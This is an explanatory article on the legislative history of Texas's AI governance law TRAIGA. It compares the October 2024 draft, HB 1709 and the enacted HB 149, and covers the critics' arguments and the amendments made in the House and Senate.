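# How Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, was narrowed from HB 1709 to HB 149

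## The October 2024 draft and HB 1709: duties for companies that use AI in important decisions

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) is a state law on the development and use of artificial intelligence, in force since 1 January 2026. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican in the Texas House of Representatives, circulated a first draft in October 2024 that would have placed broad duties on companies using AI in important decisions about people. He filed a revised version in December as House Bill 1709 (HB 1709). In March 2025 he replaced it with HB 149, a far narrower bill that kept the TRAIGA name, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025. IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* counts Texas as the fourth US state with an AI law that applies across industries.

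### Where the draft came from

Texas legislators meet in regular session only in odd-numbered years, from January to about the start of June, so Capriglione drafted the bill in the off year. He chaired the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, which issued a request for information in January 2024. According to GovTech's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*, the replies led to one of the draft's main choices, which was to regulate only high-risk systems, meaning those that could affect individual rights. He had also led the passage of a 2023 law that created a state AI advisory council to study how government agencies used the technology. He co-chaired that council, according to Covington's *Texas Legislature to Consider Sweeping AI Legislation in 2025* (2024), a law firm's note on the draft. On 28 October 2024 he emailed the 41-page text to interested parties and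 asked for comments by 18 November.

He said more than 300 industry experts and others had already contributed. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmaker unveils sweeping AI bill for 2025* also reported his argument that legislators had waited 30 years to regulate consumer data privacy and should not repeat the mistake with AI. (He had led the passage of Texas's privacy law in 2023.) He also thought rules would give investors certainty.

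Much of the draft's structure came from outside Texas. Capriglione sat on the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan group of state legislators that James Maroney, a Democratic senator in Connecticut, set up in 2023. The group began with a little over 60 members, Pluribus News reported, and had more than 200, from over 45 states, by October 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a Washington think tank, convened the meetings. Maroney's own AI bill failed in Connecticut in 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont opposed it, but Robert Rodriguez, another member of the steering committee, sponsored a version that passed in Colorado. Colorado's governor signed that version, the Colorado AI Act, on 17 May 2024, making it the first law on this model.

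The model covers decisions that greatly affect a person, such as those about a job, a loan, a school place, health care or housing. These are called "consequential decisions", and an AI system that plays a big enough part in one is "high-risk". The company that builds such a system (the developer) and the company that uses it (the deployer, for example a bank) must each take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawful discrimination against a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. Most of the other duties are ways of showing that care. The official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), includes an impact assessment among the deployer's duties. This is a written review of the system's purpose, data, performance, risks and safeguards. In court, a company that has met the listed duties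 has a presumption in its favour, which the state must rebut.

The working group's influence on the Texas draft became contentious. MultiState's *Texas Proposal Targets AI Developers, Deployers, and Distributors*, a newsletter on state AI bills, described the draft as a likely preview of model legislation that group members would introduce in about a dozen states. In an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, the members had promised draft models by January 2025 but warned that no member's bill implied endorsement by the others. Opponents of state AI laws attacked the Future of Privacy Forum's work with the group. The forum replied in February 2025 that it had played no role in the Texas bill, and that Capriglione had worked on the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative organisation.

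Much of the draft's wording comes from Colorado, though that reply may well be accurate about who helped with the drafting. *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), the Colorado AI Act, lists seven things an impact assessment must contain. Capriglione's October draft, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, repeated all seven in the same order and almost the same words, then added an eighth on cybersecurity.

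The October draft also went further than Colorado's law in several places. It listed fifteen fields of consequential decisions, including food, water, criminal sentencing and elections, while Colorado's law lists eight. It put duties on "distributors", companies that bring someone else's AI system to market, and it banned some uses of AI outright, as the European Union's AI Act does. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Lawmaker Files Comprehensive AI Bill With Red State Touch* (2024) judged the draft's consumer protections broader than Colorado's and its reporting requirements for businesses looser. The draft did require developers to inform the attorney general when a high-risk system posed certain risks, a clause Covington overlooked when it wrote that the draft had no reporting duty for developers.

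### What HB 1709 would have required

Capriglione filed HB 1709 on 23 December 2024, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Most of the bill depended on its definition of a high-risk AI system. *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, the text of HB 1709, counted a system as high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. A factor was substantial only if the people making the decision considered it, it was likely to alter the outcome, and it weighed more heavily than any other factor. Consequential decisions now fell into thirteen fields, including work, credit, schooling, housing, insurance, health care, utilities, parole and voting.

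The definition of a high-risk system excluded a long list of ordinary technologies, such as spreadsheets, spam filters, firewalls and fraud detection. This list had very little effect, because each item lost its protection if it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and a system that was not a substantial factor fell outside the definition anyway. The exemption for small businesses mattered much more, because it freed any company that met the US Small Business Administration's definition of a small business from the whole chapter, whatever its AI system did.

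Suppose a larger company, such as a bank, buys a credit-scoring system that outweighs everything else in its loan decisions. Before delivery, the developer would have to give the bank a written "High-Risk Report" covering how to use the system and how not to, its known limitations and discrimination risks, and the type of data behind it. The report would also have to include performance figures on accuracy, explainability, transparency, reliability and security, following guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. If someone later modified the system in a way that raised the risk of discrimination, the developer would have 30 days to give the bank updated information.

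Before using the system, the bank, like the developer, would need a risk management policy explaining how it planned to find and reduce discrimination risks. The policy would be scaled to the bank's size and the sensitivity of the data. The bank would also have to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any modification that raised the risk of discrimination. A contractor could write the assessment, one assessment could cover several comparable systems, and a similar assessment written for another law would satisfy the requirement. The bank would have to keep the records for at least three years after it last deployed the system.

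If the system was meant to interact with consumers, the bank would have to tell the loan applicant, before or during the interaction, that this was an AI system, what decision it might make, which factors counted, and how human and automated parts worked together. The bank would have to do this even if all of it was obvious. But a system that only shows a score to a loan officer arguably does not interact with consumers, in which case the bank would not have to give notice. Colorado's act, by contrast, requires the deployer to notify people whenever a high-risk system will be used to help make a decision about them.

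The right of appeal had a similar gap. A consumer could appeal a decision that harmed their "health, safety, or fundamental rights" and demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused car loan is plainly a consequential decision under the bill, but it is much less clear whether it affects a fundamental right. Capriglione also did not specify who would hear the appeal, by when, or whether a person had to review the case, whereas Colorado's legislators had asked for human review where technically feasible.

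If the bank learned that the system had caused discrimination, it would have to notify the affected consumers as soon as practicable, and either the attorney general, the industry's regulator or a new state AI council. A bank with reason to believe that the system broke any of the bill's rules would have to stop using it until the problem was fixed. A developer in the same position might have to withdraw, disable or recall the product. Developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, would have to keep detailed records of their training data.

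Apart from all this stood a set of outright bans, which applied to any AI system, high-risk or not:

- manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive techniques into decisions likely to cause significant harm
- giving people a "social score" based on their behaviour or personal characteristics
- identifying specific individuals with a system built on biometric identifiers, such as face geometry, and on images gathered from the internet or other public sources
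- inferring sensitive attributes, such as race, religion or political opinions, from biometric identifiers
- exploiting characteristics such as age, disability or economic situation to distort someone's behaviour in a harmful way
- producing, or being capable of producing, child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes

The small-business exemption also covered the bans, because they were in the same chapter. Orrick's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), another law firm's summary, also concluded that a small business would have no obligations at all. The drafters probably didn't intend this, but a start-up with a handful of employees could have built a social-scoring system without breaking this law, while a large company could not have tested one even in the state's own test programme.

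Only the state could enforce the bill. The attorney general would first notify a company of an alleged violation, and the company would avoid a penalty if it fixed the problem within 30 days (the "cure period") and documented the fix. State agencies could separately suspend or revoke the licences of people who broke the bans, or fine them up to $100,000. The bill would also override city and county rules on high-risk AI (known as preemption).

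HB 1709 would also have amended the 2023 privacy law to let Texans find out whether and why a company used their personal data in an AI system, and opt out of the sale of their data for that use. It would have created a Texas Artificial Intelligence Council attached to the governor's office, with eight voting members from the public and two non-voting legislators. The council could have issued advisory opinions to state agencies, looked into undue influence by technology companies over regulation, and adopted rules, including standards for ethical AI development. The council's rules had to be "necessary to administer its duties", so it is unclear whether such a standard could have bound a private company. The bill also provided money for AI training in schools, colleges and businesses, and created a "regulatory sandbox", in which approved companies could test AI systems for up to 36 months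 exempt from most of the bill's duties but not from its bans. The bill was to take effect on 1 September 2025.

### What changed between October and December

By the time he filed HB 1709, Capriglione had already cut several duties from the October 2024 draft and raised the fines for breaking those that remained.

| | October draft | HB 1709 as filed |
|---|---|---|
| Part the AI must play | "Contributing factor": meant to be considered, alone or with other criteria | "Substantial factor": likely to alter the outcome, and weightier than any other factor |
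| Impact assessment | Twice a year | Once a year |
| Human oversight by trained staff | Duty of every deployer | No such duty |
| Emotion recognition without consent | Banned | No ban |
| Consumer lawsuits over banned uses | Yes, for court orders but not damages | None |
| Deployer's report of discrimination | Within 10 days, even if only likely | As soon as practicable, once it has happened |
| Fine for an ordinary violation left uncured | $5,000 to $10,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 |
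| Fine for a banned use | $40,000 to $100,000 | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| Fine per day of continued violation | $1,000 to $20,000 | $2,000 to $40,000 |

The first row matters most because it determines which systems the duties cover. Suppose the loan officer weighs an AI credit score at 30 percent, the applicant's income at 35 percent and existing debts at 35 percent. Under the October draft, the system is high-risk because the bank means the officer to consider the score along with other criteria. It is also high-risk in Colorado, where a substantial factor only has to assist in the decision, be capable of altering the outcome and come from an AI system. Under HB 1709, it is not high-risk, because income and debts each count for more than the score. The Texas bill and the Colorado act both used the phrase "substantial factor", so readers could easily have missed how much narrower the Texas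 test was.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, was among the supporters of a strong law who saw a problem with the change. He told Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, that a company could now avoid the bill's duties by having an employee rubber-stamp whatever the software recommended. This might not have worked, because if the employee approves everything, the recommendation still outweighs every other factor in practice. But the bill offered no way to measure a factor's weight, and the company would hold most of the evidence about how a decision was made. HB 1709 made the problem worse by dropping the October draft's requirement that the people overseeing such decisions have the competence, training and authority to do so.

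The ban on emotion recognition was probably the most sweeping provision that HB 1709 dropped. Capriglione's October draft had prohibited any AI system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without express consent, regardless of the system's purpose. An ordinary chatbot can guess from a message that its writer is upset, so the clause, read literally, covered most general-purpose language models. HB 1709 also changed two of the biometric bans to depend on the purpose for which someone built or deployed a system instead of what the system could do. It kept the capability wording for child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes, which critics soon noticed.

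Consumers lost their only route to court, the draft's private right of action, which would have let an affected person sue without waiting for the state. The right covered only the banned uses, and a court could issue declarations and orders and award legal fees, but not damages. EPIC, a privacy group that briefed the multistate working group on the Texas and Connecticut bills, urged legislators to include such a right.

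A less noticeable edit changed the meaning of discrimination. The draft, like Colorado's act, referred to unlawful differential "treatment or impact". "Impact" points to disparate impact, which occurs when a rule or tool that is neutral on its face produces worse results for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. HB 1709 referred only to discrimination that violated state or federal law. It no longer mentioned disparate impact, which would still have counted wherever existing law forbade it.

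Some changes made HB 1709 stricter than the October draft. The bill raised fines for ordinary violations tenfold and gave the attorney general the power to demand a company's impact assessments as well as its risk policy. It also widened the definition of AI to cover machine learning in general. The draft had covered only systems able to learn from the effects of their own earlier actions, which seems to leave out a model that stays fixed after training.

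Several law firms missed the revision. In a National Law Review alert, *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and Its Potential Impact on Employers*, K&L Gates linked to the text of HB 1709 and quoted its new list of consequential decisions, but told employers to expect twice-yearly impact assessments, mandatory human oversight and the "contributing factor" test, all of which came from the October draft. Orrick made the same kind of mistake on 23 January 2025, a month after the bill was filed, when it said "the current version" included the contributing-factor test, the emotion-recognition ban and private lawsuits. Two weeks earlier, Meyer had correctly reported the annual assessments, the new test and the higher fines in *Fortune*. Commentary from that winter is therefore unreliable on HB 1709 unless checked against the bill.

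The K&L Gates alert also assumed that HB 1709 covered employers, but the bill's text is unclear on this. Capriglione listed employment among the consequential decisions, but he defined such a decision by its effect on a "consumer", and a consumer as a Texas resident acting only in an individual or household context. The definition expressly excluded anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context". In the October draft, as in Colorado, a consumer had been any resident of the state. Read strictly, the new definition cancels the employment item. An employee up for promotion is acting in an employment context and so is not a consumer, which means the decision is not consequential and the software behind it is not high-risk. A court might have resisted that reading, since it makes a listed item meaningless and the bill was to be construed broadly. A court might also have distinguished job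 applicants, who are not yet employees, from people already on the payroll. Nothing in HB 1709 settles the point, although hiring was one of the uses that had prompted laws of this kind.

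## Why HB 1709 was abandoned: the critics, their arguments and the change in Washington

HB 1709 never advanced. On 14 March 2025, the last day for filing new bills, Capriglione introduced HB 149 to replace it. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* reported that free-market and libertarian groups had "pilloried" the earlier bill. These groups had started campaigning against it before it was given a number.

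### Who opposed the bill, and who wanted it stronger

Three days after Capriglione circulated the October draft, the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, published *Texas Should Reject the European Path Toward AI Regulation*, in which senior fellow Adam Thierer attacked the draft. Thierer wanted Texas to drop the Colorado model and follow a Utah law under which companies and state officials test new approaches to regulation together. But he praised the draft's sandbox and training grants.

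Thierer then joined Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and 22 others in a letter to Texas legislators, which Texas Policy Research (2024) had posted by December. The letter, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, calls the draft "a restrictive, blue-state model that hampers innovation". The signatories asked legislators to rely on existing laws, again using Utah as the example. Several of them represented groups in other states, such as Minnesota and Oklahoma.

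The Texas Public Policy Foundation did not sign, and neither did the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The foundation had reportedly worked with Capriglione on the bill, and it hosted him on a panel in November 2024. That month it also published *Promise and Peril* (Whiting and Dunmoyer, 2024), a paper on how Texas could lead on responsible AI policy. Dunmoyer later supported HB 149's "guardrails" in The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025). Conservative groups were therefore split over whether Texas needed an AI law at all.

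The most detailed criticism came from Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. He covered the October draft in *California Hold My Beer* and HB 1709 in *Texas Plows Ahead* (2 January 2025), both published in Hyperdimensional. In the second essay he welcomed two concessions, the end of private lawsuits and the narrower "substantial factor" test, but he still thought HB 1709 was the most aggressive American AI bill with a serious chance of becoming law.

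Business lobbies asked for more specific changes. The Insurance Council of Texas, which represents over 400 insurers, wrote to Capriglione about the October draft. It asked him to remove the private lawsuits and to exempt insurers, since the state's insurance department already polices unfair discrimination. It also complained that the term "contributing factor" was vague. HB 1709 dropped both the lawsuits and the term, but it kept insurance among the consequential decisions. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by Alphabet and Microsoft, told Meyer that any such rules should come from the federal government.

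Consumer groups, by contrast, supported the bill or wanted it strengthened. In Consumer Reports' *Statement on the unveiling of a draft Texas artificial intelligence bill*, the policy analyst Grace Gedye welcomed the draft and offered to help strengthen it, so that people would get the information they need when AI affects a loan, a flat or an insurance premium. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted the "substantial factor" loophole closed. In *FAQ for Texas TRAIGA skeptics*, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI rules, argued to conservatives that insurance, health care and air travel all thrive under regulation.

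### The objections, tested against the bill

Several critics pointed out that discrimination is already illegal. Omaar said the bill would add a third layer of regulation on top of federal and state law. But HB 1709 outlawed no new kind of discrimination. It defined algorithmic discrimination as discrimination that existing law already forbade, and added a duty to look for it in advance and, in some cases, to tell people about it. A rejected tenant cannot easily sue over a biased screening tool without knowing that the landlord used one.

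The main practical objection was the cost of that duty. Ball imagined a company hiring one employee and listed seven ways it might use AI, from writing the job description to setting the salary. He thought each use would probably need its own impact assessment, which the company would have to redo every year and after every substantial modification. He wrote that leading language models undergo such modifications almost monthly. He put the possible fines for neglecting these assessments at $350,000 to $1.4 million.

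Much of this example conflicts with the bill's text, even assuming that the bill covered hiring. Capriglione defined a substantial modification as a deliberate change that reasonably increases the risk of discrimination, so a routine update would not count. Interview-scheduling software hardly outweighs every other factor in who gets a job, but software that rejects most applicants before a person sees them probably does, and Ball was right to include it. The 30-day cure period meant that a firm unaware of the law would have learned of it before paying any fine.

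The coalition letter said the burden would fall hardest on small businesses, although both the October draft and HB 1709 exempted them. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer, made the point better in Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), arguing that a growing start-up would have to prepare for the full set of duties before it lost the exemption. None of these critics estimated what an assessment would cost.

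Roberts also argued that the bill's main definitions were circular because "substantial factor" and "consequential decision" each relied on the other. He misread the bill, which defined consequential decisions by a fixed list of fields, without mentioning substantial factors. His complaint that the bill gave no guidance on applying the "substantial factor" test was stronger. Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* wrongly warned that any AI tool in these fields could face the duties "regardless of its actual influence on decision-making", when the test made the duties depend on that influence.

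Ball and Thierer both noticed that the exemption for open-source AI was muddled. HB 1709 defined an open-source system partly by how much its developer disclosed about the training data, but the exemption's disclosure requirement covered only the model's weights and technical architecture. The developer also had to take "reasonable steps to ensure" that nobody could use the system for high-risk purposes without substantially modifying it. Anyone can download an open language model and ask it to rank tenants, so it is hard to see what those steps could have been.

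Ball's most fundamental objection concerned unintentional discrimination. Existing law still allows some claims based on disparate impact, and Ball argued that the whole bill depended on them, because there is little point in making a company report that it does not intend to discriminate. That seems right, but he overstated the liability when he suggested that a bad outcome for a protected group would be enough to make a company liable. The bill required companies to take reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks, and a company that had completed its paperwork had a presumption in its favour.

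A reader of Hyperdimensional gave the supporters' answer in a comment, arguing that systems trained on Amazon's hiring data had reproduced the company's past discrimination and that such everyday uses need rules because they are so common. Such software can discriminate without anyone intending it to, and a law limited to intentional discrimination would not cover those cases. Better drafting could not have settled that disagreement. The dispute also made the bill awkward for a Republican to defend, since Ball tied disparate impact to the fight over diversity programmes and "wokeness". A news story excerpted by R Street used the same label in its headline, *Consumer group finds flaws in 'woke' Texas AI bill*.

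The ban on systems "capable of producing" child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes was badly drafted. A general-purpose image generator may be able to produce such images if a user gets around its safeguards, and the clause did not account for safeguards or the developer's purpose. Read literally, it could have outlawed the generator. Even Scherer, who wanted a tougher bill, told Meyer that the provision raised free-speech concerns.

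Ball had made a similar argument about the October draft's ban on inferring emotions, which he thought would accidentally outlaw GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could hear a user's tone of voice. Roberts and the Reason Foundation were still attacking that ban in 2025, after HB 1709 had dropped it. Reason also said that HB 1709 let consumers sue, which was no longer true. Its warning about the face and voice checks that banks use against fraud was partly right, because the bill would have banned a system built partly on photographs from the web but allowed one built only on scans that customers had supplied.

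Ball called the proposed Texas Artificial Intelligence Council the most powerful AI regulator in America because it could adopt standards for "ethical" AI. Thierer complained that the October draft left words like "ethical" for officials to interpret. But HB 1709 gave the council no power to fine or sue anyone. To keep AI ethical, the council was to find gaps in the criminal code and one chapter of civil law and recommend changes to the legislature. The rulemaking clause was still loose enough to worry companies, which could not know whether a future council would try to make its ethical standards binding.

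The charge that HB 1709 copied Europe was partly true. Fulton Jeang's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), from a Texas law firm, notes that the bill's ban on subliminal manipulation largely followed the wording of the EU's AI Act. Thierer went further, likening the Texas duties to Europe's "conformity assessments", checks that a company must complete before it can sell a high-risk system. But HB 1709 required no official approval, and a deployer could keep its assessment private unless the attorney general demanded it. Ball himself joked that companies would write these reports mostly to themselves and leave them in a drawer. Scherer called the bill "not nearly as broad or as burdensome" as the European act.

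The label "blue-state" fairly described Colorado, where the model first became law, but Capriglione had presented his draft as friendlier to business than Colorado's act, according to MultiState. The coalition's best evidence was that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had signed the act with open misgivings and asked Congress for a national standard to replace the states' rules.

### Washington after 20 January 2025

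Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI the same day. Three days later he ordered federal officials to find and undo policies that held back American AI. Neither order stopped states from passing their own laws, but critics of HB 1709, a Republican bill, could now argue that it conflicted with a Republican president's policy.

Ball had already done so before the inauguration, writing that he would struggle to invent a bill more at odds with the party's priorities. The Reason Foundation, in its commentary on HB 1709, quoted Vice President J.D. Vance, who had told a summit in France in early February that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies. The foundation also warned that regulation could drive away investments such as Stargate, a planned $500 billion programme of data centres. Pluribus News reported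 that the administration's hands-off approach, and warnings of an AI arms race with China, gave the earlier criticisms more force.

Capriglione defended the bill at first. In February he told Pluribus News that "there are valid reasons for Texans to demand accountability" over AI, citing both algorithmic bias and censorship. He also promised to keep working with stakeholders. He had already acknowledged at the November panel that "the red lines on what people want sometimes contradict with one another," according to Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmaker Proposes Measure to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Development*.

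### Why Capriglione started again

The only explanation on record from the time came from Spencer Ward, executive director of Capriglione's Innovation and Technology Caucus, who told Pluribus News that the new bill better reflected "stakeholder input" from various groups over the previous few months. He did not name the groups. Capriglione later told IAPP that he had listened to industry and had not wanted an overburdensome law, so business objections played a part by his own account. But Covington had reported that Capriglione spent nearly a year collecting industry's views before he released the October draft, and those consultations produced a bill that imposed many duties. Either the advice changed after that or he gave it more weight.

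The text of HB 149 offers some evidence that the free-market critics influenced the bill. It dropped the high-risk category and the impact assessments, and it stated that disparate impact alone could not prove an intent to discriminate. These changes addressed the central complaints of Thierer and Ball and were the opposite of what consumer groups had wanted. But Capriglione also removed the small-business exemption, kept the council, and added a ban on political censorship by AI, none of which the free-market critics had requested. Their criticism therefore explains the cuts much better than the additions. The censorship ban fits a concern that Capriglione himself had raised in February.

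The Transparency Coalition blamed the technology lobby. In *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), it argued that Trump's alliance with companies such as Meta, Google and Amazon emboldened the lobby to fight all AI rules, and that Capriglione's fellow Republicans turned against the bill in February. This is plausible, but the coalition identified no company that had lobbied against HB 1709 and no legislator who had changed sides. The insurers' letter is direct evidence of lobbying, but it concerned the October draft, and Capriglione had met some of its demands by December.

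The case that Trump's return to office influenced the rewrite rests mostly on timing. The law firm Goodwin (2025) linked the rewrite to the Republican victory in November 2024. But Capriglione filed HB 1709 seven weeks after that election, with higher fines than in the draft, so the result alone did not deter him. The inauguration and the February criticism fit the timing better, since both came between that filing and the rewrite. But the filing deadline is enough to explain why the new bill appeared on 14 March. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill later that month, too late to have influenced the decision.

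No one published a count of votes. In January, Ball understood that the Speaker of the Texas House supported HB 1709, as did most of the legislators Ball had heard from. He rated its chances at least as high as those of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024. About a month later, State Senator Lois Kolkhorst's office replied to one of his readers, promising to consider his analysis. By 17 February, Fisher Phillips' *Texas Considers Sweeping AI Legislation* (2025) put the odds of the bill passing in its existing form below 50 percent and described Republican leaders as somewhat divided. The law firm did not explain how it had reached that figure.

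Objections from business and free-market groups probably determined most of what Capriglione cut, and his own remarks and the changes in the text support this. The new administration probably made those objections harder for a Republican to resist, though nobody involved in the rewrite has confirmed it.

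## HB 149 from filing to signature: what was cut, kept and added, March to June 2025

Capriglione made the deepest cuts before he filed HB 149 on 14 March 2025. The filed bill omitted HB 1709's category of high-risk AI systems and every duty attached to those systems. Over the next eleven weeks, the House and Senate mostly added exemptions. They also removed two protections for individuals that were in the filed bill and added a ban on sexual chatbots that imitate children.

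| | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed | House-passed | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Yearly, for high-risk systems | None | None | None |
| Who must disclose AI use | Deployers of high-risk systems that interact with consumers | Government agencies | Government agencies | Government agencies and health-care providers |
| Ban on social scoring and biometric identification | Everyone except small businesses | Government only | Government only | Government, except hospital districts and public universities |
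| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | Ban, if intentional | Same, but insurers exempt | Same, plus a provision for banks |
| Child abuse imagery and sexual deepfakes | Ban on systems "capable of producing" them | Ban on systems with that "sole intent" | Same | Same |
| Sexual chatbots imitating children | No ban | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Political viewpoint discrimination | No ban | Ban | No ban | No ban |
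| Right to appeal AI decisions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Small-business exemption | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cure period | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |

### What Capriglione cut before filing

The text that Capriglione filed did not require private companies to assess their AI systems or take reasonable care against discrimination, and only government agencies had to tell people that they were using AI. He also dropped the record-keeping rules for generative AI, the new privacy rights over data used in AI systems, and the money for AI training.

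Private companies now faced little more than a short list of banned uses. Capriglione replaced the ban on subliminal manipulation with a ban on intentionally building or using AI systems to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. He limited the bans on social scoring and biometric identification to government, and dropped the bans on inferring sensitive attributes and on exploiting people's age, disability or economic situation. The filed text still defined "sensitive personal attribute", a term it no longer used, defined "personal data" twice, and broke off mid-sentence in its rules for the AI council. He had probably finished it in a hurry to meet the filing deadline.

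Companies remained subject to an older Texas law that required them to get consent before capturing someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or face geometry for a commercial purpose. HB 149 clarified that a person's photo being online does not by itself count as consent, but the Senate later made an exception for photos that people had posted of themselves. The bill also let companies train AI systems on biometric data without following the older law, unless they were trying to identify a specific individual.

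The new rule on discrimination was the largest substantive change. HB 149 makes it illegal to build or use AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against people in a protected class. The rule therefore covers disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact, which means unequal results between groups, can be evidence of that intent but cannot prove it alone. The attorney general also needs something more, such as an email in which a manager asks for software that screens out a particular group.

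This narrower rule did fix one problem with HB 1709, whose definition of a consumer seemed to exclude employees. HB 149's discrimination ban protects members of a protected class whether or not they are consumers, so an employer that deliberately used AI to reject older applicants would violate it.

The ban on systems for child abuse imagery and unlawful sexual deepfakes now applied only to systems whose "sole intent" was to produce such material, so it no longer threatened general-purpose image generators. This change probably went too far, because the developer of an app that undresses people in photographs could add an ordinary photo editor and argue that the app has another purpose. The filed text at least directed attention to the system's marketing and terms of use, which would have made that argument harder.

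Capriglione also made parts of the bill broader than HB 1709. HB 149 dropped the earlier bill's small-business exemption, so its bans cover a start-up with three employees as well as a large company. It overrides any city or county rule on the use of AI, while HB 1709 would have overridden only local rules on high-risk AI. A Texas city could not, for example, require landlords to carry out the impact assessments dropped from HB 1709.

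### What the House removed and added

The House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency heard testimony on 26 March and approved a rewritten version on 2 April, according to the Texas Legislature's *Summary of Committee Action* (2025). The committee's *Bill Analysis*, its official account of the changes, cites testimony that unchecked AI systems "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions". This was an odd justification because the bill prohibited only intentional discrimination.

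The rewrite also removed the right to appeal AI decisions, the last remaining provision that would have let an individual demand an explanation from a private company. The committee gave no reason for removing it. The filed text had extended the right in HB 1709 to decisions that harmed a consumer's welfare. But the right covered only decisions "made by" an AI system, so a company might have argued that it did not apply when an employee made the decision on the software's advice.

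The committee exempted insurers from the discrimination ban if they were already subject to insurance laws on unfair practices. The exemption, which the Insurance Council of Texas had requested in response to the October draft, also covered developers of the AI systems that insurers use. Another new clause made clear that HB 149 gives individuals no right to sue. In *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee*, TCJL, a business group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, welcomed that clause and the extra protections for defendants, and reported that the committee's vote was unanimous.

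The committee kept the ban on political viewpoint discrimination but weakened it. As filed, the ban would have stopped social media platforms and other online services from using AI to block, demote or demonetise users because of their political speech. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told Pluribus News that the provision was "surprising and disappointing", because the US Supreme Court had more or less rejected similar rules on content moderation. LegiPlex's *Texas House Bill HB149 Compare Versions* shows that the committee then exempted speech that violated a developer's or deployer's published terms of service. Platforms write their own terms, so they could largely have decided what the ban covered.

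Capriglione himself amended the bill during the House debate on 22 April, replacing the ban with a rule against developing or deploying AI with the "sole intent" of infringing someone's rights under the US Constitution. The new rule probably does little to restrain private platforms, because those rights mostly protect people from governments and companies rarely act for only one purpose.

The following day he added the ban on chatbots. The Texas Legislature's copy of that amendment prohibits intentionally developing or distributing an AI system "capable of" text conversations in which it describes sexual conduct while imitating a child. This brought back the capability test that had made HB 1709's imagery ban so broad, although the word "intentionally" limited it somewhat. The final law applies only to a system that "engages in" such conversations. The same amendment dropped a requirement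 that courts consider a system's marketing and terms of use when deciding whether its sole intent was to produce illegal images, though courts can still consider them.

### What the Senate changed

Senator Charles Schwertner, a Republican, sponsored the bill in the Senate, which made its definition of AI much broader. Capriglione's House-passed text covered machine learning and related technology that uses data to train statistical models. The final text covers any "machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, decisions or content. A program that applies rules written by experts, without learning from data, might now count as AI. The practical effect is modest because most of the bans depend on intent.

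The Senate committee also rewrote the rule on health care. The House version had only allowed agencies to include the AI notice in forms that patients sign. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the new version requires "the provider" to give the notice whenever AI is used "in relation to" a health service or treatment. The patient must receive it no later than the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

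The wording leaves some doubt about whether the health-care disclosure rule binds private doctors and hospitals. It requires providers to give "the disclosure under Subsection (b)", which applies only to government agencies. But the rule names providers separately, without limiting them to public ones, and it would add little if it covered only agencies that already had to give notice. Private providers therefore probably have to comply. It is less clear what they should tell patients, because Subsection (b) requires notice that a person "is interacting with" an AI system, and a patient whose doctor uses AI software to read an X-ray does not interact with it.

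On 23 May, Schwertner amended the bill on the Senate floor to exclude hospital districts and public universities from the definition of a "governmental entity". The Texas Legislature's text of the amendment includes no explanation. The exclusion exempts those institutions from the bans on social scoring and biometric identification. It may not exempt them from the duty to disclose AI use, because that duty applies to a "governmental agency", a term the law does not define.

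Banks received only conditional protection from the discrimination ban. A federally insured financial institution is treated as complying with the ban if it "complies with all federal and state banking laws and regulations". Read literally, this provision would stop protecting a bank that broke any banking rule, even one unrelated to discrimination. Schwertner probably added it on the Senate floor, since the Senate Research Center's analysis of the committee version lists a definition of "financial institution" but no rule that uses it, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records two other Schwertner amendments on 23 May.

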